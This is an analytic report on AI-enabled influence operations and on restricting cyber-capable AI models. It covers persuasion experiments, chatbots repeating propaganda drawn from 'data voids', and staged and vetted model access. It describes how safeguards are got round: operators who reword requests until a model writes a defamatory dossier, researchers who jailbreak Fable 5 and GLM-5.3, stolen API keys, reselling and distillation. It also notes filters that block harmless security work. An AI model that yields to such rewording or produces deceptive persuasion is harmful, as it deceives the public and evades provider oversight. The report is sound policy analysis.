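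404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* concludes that the site seems designed for language models that search the web before answering, rather than for people. Many of the site's titles are questions a person might ask a chatbot, such as whether Israel is deliberately starving Gaza. Companies use similar techniques to get AI assistants to mention their products, and Gizmodo compares the practice to writing web pages that rank highly in search engines.

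Orr Bueno (2026), in *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, sees this as a shift from influencing people to influencing the systems that inform them. The shift also weakens disclosure, because someone who gets the Hanover site's argument from a chatbot may never see the page with the small disclaimer at the bottom.

Operators write dossiers to look like intelligence reports rather than scholarship. The Malaysian operators invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups and presented them as intelligence findings. When Claude identified one dossier as political defamation, they negotiated milder wording and continued. An Iranian operation attributed false claims to real institutions, including the Brookings Institution and RAND, to borrow some of their authority without having to set up an institute of its own.

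### What researchers have only simulated or forecast

In January 2026, researchers warned about AI swarms, groups of agents that could run a campaign with little human direction. Each agent would have its own identity and memory, and the group would plan, communicate and adapt to how people responded. The researchers feared that occasional disinformation could become constant manipulation. In the valley, the made-up retired teacher might find that neighbours respond better to talk of jobs than of taxes, and the other 29 made-up residents would change their arguments by the afternoon.

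Simulations suggest that agents can coordinate an influence campaign. In a 2025 study, some agents ran a campaign on an artificial social network while others played ordinary users. Campaigning agents that knew only which others shared their goal coordinated almost as closely as agents that discussed and voted on a plan. However, the targeted users were also language models. Real people lose interest, spend time offline and already have friends whose opinions they trust, and real platforms remove accounts.

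Parts of a swarm already exist. The Iranian exile network used a shared agent platform with long-term memory files, which could keep producing content without a person directing each session. Its operators also automated live conversations and coordinated posting on Instagram. But people still ran the operation, with a committee approving the content and reviewers passing corrections to managers. The Bangladeshi system ran with less supervision but repeated a fixed routine. Anthropic describes no influence operation in which agents worked out a strategy among themselves.

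Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports on leaked internal documents suggesting that the Chinese company GoLaxy uses generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Such documents can show what a company plans or tells its clients, but they are weaker evidence of what its technology does in practice.

Earlier forecasts were only partly right. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) say researchers expected AI to make influence operations more sophisticated, but find that it has made production faster and larger in scale. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) argues that AI can improve quality as well as quantity. Both views are plausible because AI is used in very different ways, as with CopyCop's unread articles and the activist's cloned Telegram account. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI was struck by how closely the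 Russian and Iranian operations it exposed in October resembled those from before AI.

These reports describe no swarms, but that is only weak evidence that nobody is running one. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly see what people do with their own models, and an operator with good open-weight agents could keep the planning on private machines. Investigators found out about CopyCop's models largely because its articles contained obvious mistakes and Dougan talked publicly about his work, and a more careful operator might leave neither clue.

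## Does automated propaganda change what people, or AI systems, say?

If the mining company publishes 500 articles about its pit, those articles are its output. They get engagement if people in the valley read, share or argue about them. They change opinions if some residents end up more favourable to the pit than they would otherwise have been. If a resident asks a chatbot whether the pit is safe and gets the made-up institute's figures, the company has changed an AI assistant's answer, possibly without anyone visiting the institute's website.

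Each of these outcomes needs its own evidence. Researchers can count fake articles without knowing whether anybody read them, or count a million views without knowing whether anybody changed their mind.

### Output and quality

The best evidence on output comes from DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it copied articles from other outlets, mostly the Gateway Pundit and Russia's RT, with few changes. Then it began rewriting articles with AI, and one of the first rewritten articles named OpenAI's GPT-3 in its text. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) treated the switch as a natural experiment and compared 22,889 articles from before and after it.

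The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. It had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline. Including the slow months would have made the increase look bigger.

The typical article also mixed more topics, with the study's diversity score rising from 0.29 to 0.45. This score doesn't directly measure how many subjects the site covers. Articles mentioned guns and crime more often, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

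In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones, which were copied from other outlets, so the model was matching experienced partisan writers. But the study covers one site with no comparison site, and Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the site's operators changed something else at the same time. The operators did add Fox News as a source, which may account for some of the new topics.

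An earlier survey experiment in the United States supports this. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3 could write highly persuasive propaganda. When a person improved the instructions or picked the best results, its articles were sometimes as persuasive as those by foreign propagandists.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy seem to contradict this. In the operations they reviewed for the research company Graphika, they found poor grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and generic websites. But they looked at videos, images and fake accounts as well as articles, and at what operators actually published, including the mistakes. Clumsy operations are also easier to find, so the known cases are probably worse than the best AI propaganda.

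Quality may not matter much when the articles are only there to make a site look like a real news outlet, as on CopyCop's sites. DC Weekly also carried more than a dozen invented stories. One, about yachts that Ukraine's president had supposedly bought, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress.

### How far the material spreads

Investigators often use the six-category Breakout Scale to describe how an influence operation's content spreads. Nimmo (2020) argued in *The Breakout Scale* that researchers watching a live operation can't measure changes in opinion, but can see whether its content passes from one community to another. Anthropic applied the scale to eight of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report.

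| Category | How far the content gets | Anthropic's cases |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Kenya |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further | The 70 fake news sites; Malaysia; the Iranian exile network |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Iranian state institutions; Bangladesh; the operator linked to the Emirates |
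| Four | Mainstream media | Central African Republic |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians who repeat it | None |
| Six | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | None |

Most of the content drew little or no authentic engagement, partly because Anthropic closed some of the accounts before the operations could build an audience. The low ratings therefore don't show how far the operations would have got if those accounts had stayed open.

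Some of the ratings look too high. The Bangladeshi operation is in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, yet Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. By Nimmo's definition, an operation on many platforms that doesn't spread belongs in Category Two. The rating for the Emirates case also rests mainly on the number of platforms.

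The Central African operation ranks highest because it used established media. Anthropic did not rate the Russian state newsrooms that used Claude, but it matched some of Claude's text to what they published. The matches ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that aired. These outlets would have had an audience without Claude, so their reach is poor evidence of what AI added.

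View counts can also be misleading. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels with 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Some of its videos had no comments, and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts.

Propaganda that spreads among real people may still achieve nothing. In 2016, Russian operators organised two opposing rallies in Houston from thousands of miles away, which Nimmo at first considered a success. But fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. You can't judge whether the operation succeeded without knowing what the operators wanted.

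The scale can also underrate an operation that doesn't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that try to go viral but has limits for others. The Iranian exile network is only in Category Two, but it impersonated an activist to target his contacts. Testimony to the UN Human Rights Council likewise has to reach only a few diplomats.

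### The argument over CopyCop

Researchers disagree most about the Russian network CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy call engagement with its posts minimal, though they also cite the French agency VIGINUM's finding that the network had achieved very high visibility. Recorded Future reports that the network's targeted stories regularly get high organic engagement on several platforms and have reached mainstream politics before.

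Both accounts can be right, because an average over all the network's articles, most of them rewritten news, would hide a few invented stories that spread with help from influencers. Counting stories doesn't settle the matter either, since it measures output rather than effect. For example, *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025) found that covert Russian operations had overtaken official state media as the biggest source of false claims about the war in Ukraine.

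In a newer study, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who also worked on the DC Weekly study, measured conversation directly. They followed 11 invented stories about extravagant purchases by President Zelenskyy and his wife, including a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. They describe the study in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*.

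Almost no posts about Zelenskyy mentioned Cartier before that story appeared, and it is hard to repeat the story without the word. The researchers could therefore track its spread by comparing the share of X posts about Zelenskyy that mentioned Cartier before and after its release. On average, a story made up about 8% of posts about Zelenskyy in the week after its release, a figure Linvill says any marketing company would celebrate.

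This is good evidence that some CopyCop stories spread, but 8% is probably not typical. The researchers chose well-documented stories, and a story that nobody shares is less likely to become well documented. A keyword count also includes posts that mock or debunk the story. Nor can the count show what AI contributed, since these stories depended on invented evidence and friendly influencers.

SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues for a stricter standard, under which an operation has influence only if people behave differently than they would have without it. The Clemson study partly meets this standard, because posting is behaviour and the near-zero share before each story is a reasonable guide to how many people would have mentioned Cartier anyway. But some of the people who mentioned Cartier might otherwise have criticised Zelenskyy that week over something else.

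### What conversations with a chatbot do to opinions

Experiments can measure changes in opinion much more cleanly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest. In three studies with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

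The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive conditions would raise it to 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, which implies that the message alone moved people by about seven points. A month after the conversations, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

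| Change to the model or its instructions | Persuasion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in training | +1.59 points | Higher in models that then got identical further training |
| A second model chooses the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | +2.32 points | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.29 points | Down from 78% to 62% of claims in the newer GPT-4o |
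| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o | +3.50 points | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| Personal information about the user | +0.43 points | – |

Personalisation, which many people fear most, had the smallest effect. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, far more than anyone could look up in nine minutes.

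Across all the studies, 81% of claims were mostly accurate, but in the most persuasive conditions almost 30% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. One model, when told to make up information, made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A propagandist could therefore persuade people with mostly true claims, which are harder to debunk.

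Persuasion also doesn't require a leading model. Choosing the best replies raised the effect of an eight-billion-parameter model from about six points to nine, matching the older GPT-4o. Recorded Future thinks CopyCop's models are also that size.

Hackenburg and colleagues expected that AI might overtake even elite human persuaders, because no person can produce so many relevant facts so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI has now been more persuasive than expert humans in written conversations.

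### From a paid survey to a feed

The participants in the British studies had signed up for a paid survey. They could have stopped after two exchanges and still received their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so the conversations evidently held their interest. However, they had set time aside and had nothing else competing for their attention. Someone scrolling through a feed sees a post for a second or two, among unrelated posts, and may see the opposite argument next.

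Suppose the mining company puts a persuasive chatbot on its institute's website, and 200 of the valley's 10,000 voters have a full conversation with it. If each of them moves by 9.4 points, as in the experiment, average opinion in the valley moves by only 0.19 points, because the other 98% of voters never talked to the chatbot. If 40% of the effect is left a month later, on referendum day, the average shift is 0.08 points.

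Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) note in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that the operation was limited by its reliance on human labour, a limit that AI can now ease. They don't conclude that the operation failed entirely, since it also aimed to spread distrust.

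I think that is right about labour, but labour wasn't the only limit, because people also have to be willing to talk with the model. Hackenburg and colleagues say this of their own results, noting that long, fact-heavy discussions may be especially hard to bring about outside a survey. The Iranian exile network got around this by impersonating someone people already wanted to talk to, which works for dozens of contacts but is hard to do for a whole electorate.

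### What AI assistants repeat

People willingly ask AI assistants questions, so a propagandist who changes the answers doesn't have to attract an audience first. One way to change them is to publish pages for assistants to find when they search the web, as the Hanover Institute apparently tried to do. Another is to get claims into the text that developers use to train later models. Schroeder and colleagues suspect that the pro-Russian Pravda network is trying to do this, because it copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit.

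*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, tested how Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large used web searches to answer questions about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

These percentages overstate the problem, for two reasons. The first is that an answer counts as repeating a claim even if it doesn't present the claim as true. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. This was a good answer, but it still counted as repeating the claim. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. That is about 20% of all Claude's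 answers and 34% of Mistral's, which is still bad.

The second is the choice of topics. GDI deliberately picked "data voids", subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, where an assistant that searches the web finds mostly the propagandist's pages. A question about inflation or vaccines would bring up far more reliable sources, so the results don't measure how often assistants repeat propaganda in general. Some questions were also repeated, which gives less information than asking different ones. Mistral got the Volnoye question eight times, and its answers ranged from a flat yes to saying there was no evidence.

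For some propaganda, though, data voids are the right thing to test. Few journalists will write about groundwater in one valley, so the mining company's institute could easily become the main source on it. Breaking news can create a similar gap even in a widely followed subject. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia. This shows that the problem occurs in real elections, but not how many voters saw or believed the answers.

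The GDI study also doesn't specifically test automated propaganda. The Volnoye claim came from the Russian defence ministry through the state outlets TASS and Sputnik, which could have published it without AI. Automation would help mainly by producing more pages to fill more gaps.

Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers. With the list, they appeared for only one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The same claims may have been available elsewhere, though the sample is too small to rule out a benefit from blocking.

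### A false appearance of agreement

Some researchers think that looking for changed opinions misses the main danger. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI swarms could make it look as if people from many communities had independently reached the same view. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, so no single message would have to be persuasive.

Independence matters because separate mistakes tend to cancel out. If 70 people guess how many jobs a pit will create, some will guess too high and others too low, but their average might be close to the true figure of 50. If 30 fake residents then all say 80, the average rises to about 59. Anyone who relies on that average will be misled, even if no individual fake was convincing.

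In the interview with Jackson and Hendrix, Linvill says that propaganda can also do harm without changing any voter's mind, because politicians watch online conversation to learn what the public cares about. If a false story takes up 8% of the talk about Zelenskyy, a politician may conclude that voters are worried about Ukrainian corruption and act on that belief.

Both arguments are plausible, but neither has much direct evidence. Schroeder and colleagues call their predictions conditional and list things that could weaken them, such as people moving to smaller groups or relying more on trusted news outlets. The Clemson study measured what people posted, not what politicians concluded from it. A fake crowd needs an audience as much as a fake article does, and in most of the operations Anthropic found, hardly anyone outside the network was paying attention. People in the valley might soon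 notice that nobody had met the retired teacher, but this would be harder for a member of parliament 300 kilometres away to notice.

Suspicion can do harm too. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators might welcome exposure, because people who learn that much of what they read is fake may also stop trusting real people. Neighbours could then accuse a real resident who supports the pit of being a bot. By the same reasoning, researchers who exaggerate an operation's power may help it by adding to that distrust.

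DiResta says it is still unclear whether foreign campaigns influence public opinion, even when AI improves them. In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (2026), she examines a claim that Ukrainian strikes on the Russian technology company Yandex had silenced Russian bots, and finds that the evidence doesn't establish it. She also finds that such claims are getting harder to check because researchers are losing access to platform data.

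Because their access was limited, the Clemson researchers counted posts instead of collecting millions of them. This works for a word as unusual as Cartier, but it would not detect thirty fake residents who each say, in their own words, that the valley needs jobs.

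## What can controlled distribution achieve?

Well-run influence operations are hard to detect, so a developer may prefer to keep its model away from the people who would run them. OpenAI tried this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could extend a few lines of text into several paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation, so at first it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

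The delay officially lasted nine months, but it was shorter in practice because two computer science graduates published their own model of the same size in August. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of computing. It's also hard to say what the delay prevented, because nobody knows what people would have done with the full model in February.

### Ways of limiting access

Controlled distribution means limiting who can use a model, for what and when. One form is staged release, in which access widens over time, as it did with GPT-2.

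Suppose a developer has a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software. It could give access only to organisations it has vetted, such as the companies that make the software. It could instead open the model to everyone but require proof of identity for security work. It could also pass risky requests, such as help breaking into a server, to a weaker model, while students who want help with an essay still get the strong one.

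According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Such restrictions work only while the developer withholds the weights.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. It also offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that the members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

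The value of this head start depends partly on how much better the model was than those already available. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI's review of the public evidence from June, separates finding a flaw from building an exploit, a way of using the flaw in an attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploit building. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

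The improvement in finding flaws is less certain. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge in spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

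Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better ranking of flaws by severity, which save reviewers time. Some of Glasswing's success therefore probably came from the money and attention, which Anthropic could also have put behind an ordinary model. The case for keeping Mythos Preview from the public rests more on its ability to build exploits.

One company's restriction also achieves little if a rival sells the same ability to anyone. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that outside tests suggest OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber is as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI restricted its most capable cyber models too, so Anthropic's restriction of Mythos still had some value.

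### How long the head start lasts

Restricting a model gives defenders a head start that lasts until somebody publishes comparable weights, provided nobody steals the model and no rival releases an equal one first. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step simulated corporate network, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of the month before, reached step 11.

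Another test used 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web programs. The best models managed to run code of their choice on the target, the most serious outcome, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. The institutes switched off the US models' outer safeguards for the tests, so the results compare the models' capability, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

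Kimi K3 completed the whole network once in ten attempts, so its average of 17 steps can understate how close it was to a usable attack. The best US models completed the network six or seven times. In April, Glasswing partners received a model that could complete this attack more often than not. Less than four months later, anyone could download a model that could sometimes complete it. An attacker can try again after a failure, but a single success is a poor basis for estimating how often that would work. The simulated network was also undefended.

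Steps don't translate directly into months, so researchers look for the closed model that an open one matches and compare release dates. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry did this with Epoch AI's combined cyber benchmarks. The newest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), used three new simulated networks with stronger security measures.

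| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, combined benchmarks | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | – | 6–7 months |
| AISI, three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

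AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so defenders now have less time than before. For abilities in general, Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

The end date of Mythos Preview's head start is disputed. Fasano and colleagues say that comparable models "have now arrived", citing GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August. That would make the head start a little under five months. But if GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind, as Barry estimates, it is roughly level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a safer choice for the end date because it matches Mythos 5, which is slightly stronger than Mythos Preview. The head start would then be about seven months, from April to November. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, so it has some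 interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous, although in September CAISI also called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

### What defenders can do with the time

A flaw stops being useful to attackers only when users have installed the fix. Software makers often publish a fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study it to work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could do this for six recent releases of the Firefox browser, using about $1,000 of computing. A programme like Glasswing leads to many more fixes, so it may give attackers more of these opportunities unless companies deliver updates faster.

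Five to seven months is probably enough time for a browser that updates itself, but it may not be for a hospital that has to test every update with its scanners and can shut them down only at certain times.

Some open-weight developers now delay publication as well. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Two weeks gives security partners time to look for problems in the model, but leaves everyone else almost no time to repair their software. Fasano and colleagues still got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques, none of which worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

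According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training before publishing the weights, to reduce the model's ability to carry out exploits. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the exploit tasks in Moonshot's internal test, and the published version solved 81.0%. The comparison is useful because few developers report one, but the published version's exploit capability is still high.

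Moonshot also says it doesn't want open weights to advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability, and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If other open-weight developers adopted this standard, closed developers' release dates would partly determine how long defenders have to prepare. A company that rushed out a stronger model would also make it easier for others to justify publishing the weights of one.

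### How Fable 5 was switched off and on again

Withholding weights also lets a provider stop access after release, as Anthropic had to do in June. It had released one model in two forms on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, but its filters blocked many cybersecurity requests, including some that were probably harmless.

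Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. Willison had a program send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied at 9:57 p.m., and at 9:59 p.m. he got an error message recommending the older Opus 4.8.

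Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in less than five hours, which Z.ai could never do with GLM-5.3. It is less certain that the shutdown prevented any harm. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the shutdown order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration.

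Anthropic had an obvious reason to play down the problem, but it was right to compare Fable 5 with models that stayed online. If people can get the same help from one of those, withdrawing Fable 5 protects nobody. The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders. A group of US organisations got it back after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned for everyone on 1 July. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often, which Anthropic passes on to Opus 4.8.

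Governments and companies had no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify a shutdown. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the draft, severity depends on how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily they could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion because weaker models gave the same help.

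### Ways around the restrictions

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but somebody else may be using it. Software usually connects to a hosted model with an API key, a kind of password tied to a customer's account. Anthropic describes how criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole such keys during several break-ins and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. One member of the group automatically downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and passwords that developers had left in the code.

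These criminals used ordinary Claude models, but a vetted organisation can lose a key too. With few partners, the provider can at least watch each account closely, though this becomes harder as a programme grows.

Reselling causes a similar problem, but the account holder consents to it. A software firm could pass the identity check and then charge other people to send requests through its account. The mining company could buy access this way without the provider learning its name. The identity check would find nothing wrong, because the firm is real and gave its own details, though monitoring might reveal unusual traffic.

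A rival developer can get around the restrictions without running the model itself, by collecting its answers and training another model on them (distillation). Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. This is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

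The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks. This is plausible if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from public models, since their safeguards hold back the most dangerous answers. Restricting a model would then also make its dangerous abilities harder to copy. But according to Moonshot, its models also become better at hacking through training on general data and programming tasks. Preventing distillation would therefore at most slow the spread of these abilities.

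Restricting new models comes too late to keep the mining company from producing persuasive propaganda, because it can already download a model that writes persuasively. OpenAI hoped to delay access to this ability in 2019. Restrictions could still matter a little, because a stronger agent might run the whole campaign with less supervision.

### What the lack of recorded misuse means

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains only one case of misuse involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that case was illicit distillation.

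One would expect this if the restrictions worked, but there are other explanations. The report covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Only vetted partners had Mythos-class models, and Fable 5 was available to the public for about two of those nine months, so criminals had little time to start using it and Anthropic had little time to catch them. The company also selected the most notable cases, and it can't count misuse it never noticed.

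Fable 5's handling of risky requests further complicates the comparison. If it blocks an attacker's request and Opus 4.8 answers instead, the resulting harm may be recorded as misuse of Opus. This would still count as a success for the restrictions if Opus gave less useful help. But the Russian-linked group GTG-20006 managed without the best models, so withholding them doesn't necessarily stop an attack.

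The evidence suggests that Anthropic avoided an obvious failure, in which attackers quickly take over a restricted model and use it widely. Estimating how many attacks the restrictions prevented would require knowing how many people tried to misuse each model and what they did when they failed.

### Who pays for the restrictions

Vetted access favours organisations that the developer already knows. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes Glasswing as limited to a few major technology companies. Axios reports that companies and governments have been clamouring for access to such models to see what threats they will face.

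Smaller countries still benefit when Glasswing partners fix software that everyone uses, such as browsers and operating systems, but much less when the weak point is a tax system that only one country uses. The maintainers of that system get no head start before attackers eventually get an open-weight model that can examine it. Moonshot similarly argues that open weights help teams check old code that rarely gets a security review.

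Controls can also hinder independent researchers, whose legitimate work often looks like an attack. The filters on Fable 5 deliberately block ambiguous requests, such as searching for vulnerabilities, so they restrict honest security researchers more than most users. Price is another barrier. AISI estimates that a full-length run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help criminals as much as they help small security teams.

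Controlled distribution also gives a few companies a lot of power. They decide which organisations can protect themselves first, and some of those organisations are their customers or competitors. The companies drafting the standard for serious jailbreaks would have to apply it to their own products. Vetting by an independent body could reduce this conflict of interest, but a government can use the same power for its own ends. When the US restored access to Mythos 5, selected US organisations got it first, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners at the end of June.

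The order could also make hosted models less attractive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need internal checks on AI users' nationality. A European company that could suddenly lose access to a hosted model has a good reason to download a model instead, even one with weaker safeguards.

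### The rules on release

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 mostly relies on cooperation. It directed agencies to adopt a voluntary framework by 1 August for reviewing models before release. They were also to develop classified tests of cyber capability to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Ten days after the order, the government used mandatory export controls against Anthropic.

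Anthropic has since promised to give the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and it wants binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers. US rules may bind American companies equally, but they give the government much less control over a Chinese developer that publishes its weights.

The European Union's AI Act is binding and covers open-weight models in the EU market. It exempts free, open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of systemic-risk models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

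The European Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, which works for a hosted model such as Fable 5 but not for downloaded copies. For open-weight models, the Act's duties to test and reduce risks are therefore most useful before publication, while the developer can still delay it.

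## What can safeguards and monitoring on hosted models catch?

A criminal who passes an identity check, or steals the key of a company that passed one, still has to send every request through the provider's servers, where the provider can look for signs of misuse.

### From a refusal to a ban

A hosted model may refuse if the mining company asks it for letters from thirty residents who don't exist. The company can then ask for a single letter from a retired teacher, a request a novelist might also make.

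Classifiers are automated systems, usually much smaller than the model they protect, that sort requests and answers into acceptable and unacceptable. Anthropic runs them on every request to its Fable models. It passes most flagged requests to a weaker model but blocks some completely, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning. A classifier that looks for weapons or hacking would let the teacher's letter through.

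The pattern is easier to see across the whole account, which has been used to write letters as thirty different residents in a week, all in favour of the pit. Software can flag such accounts, and an investigator can then read some of the conversations and check whether the letters have appeared in the local newspaper. The account might belong to a covert campaign or to a teacher preparing a lesson on persuasive writing.

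If the activity is a campaign, the provider can ban the account and any others linked to it. It can also share indicators, such as email addresses and website names, so that other companies can look for the same people. Anthropic says it did so where appropriate in the cases it described in September 2026.

### What classifiers catch and what they cost

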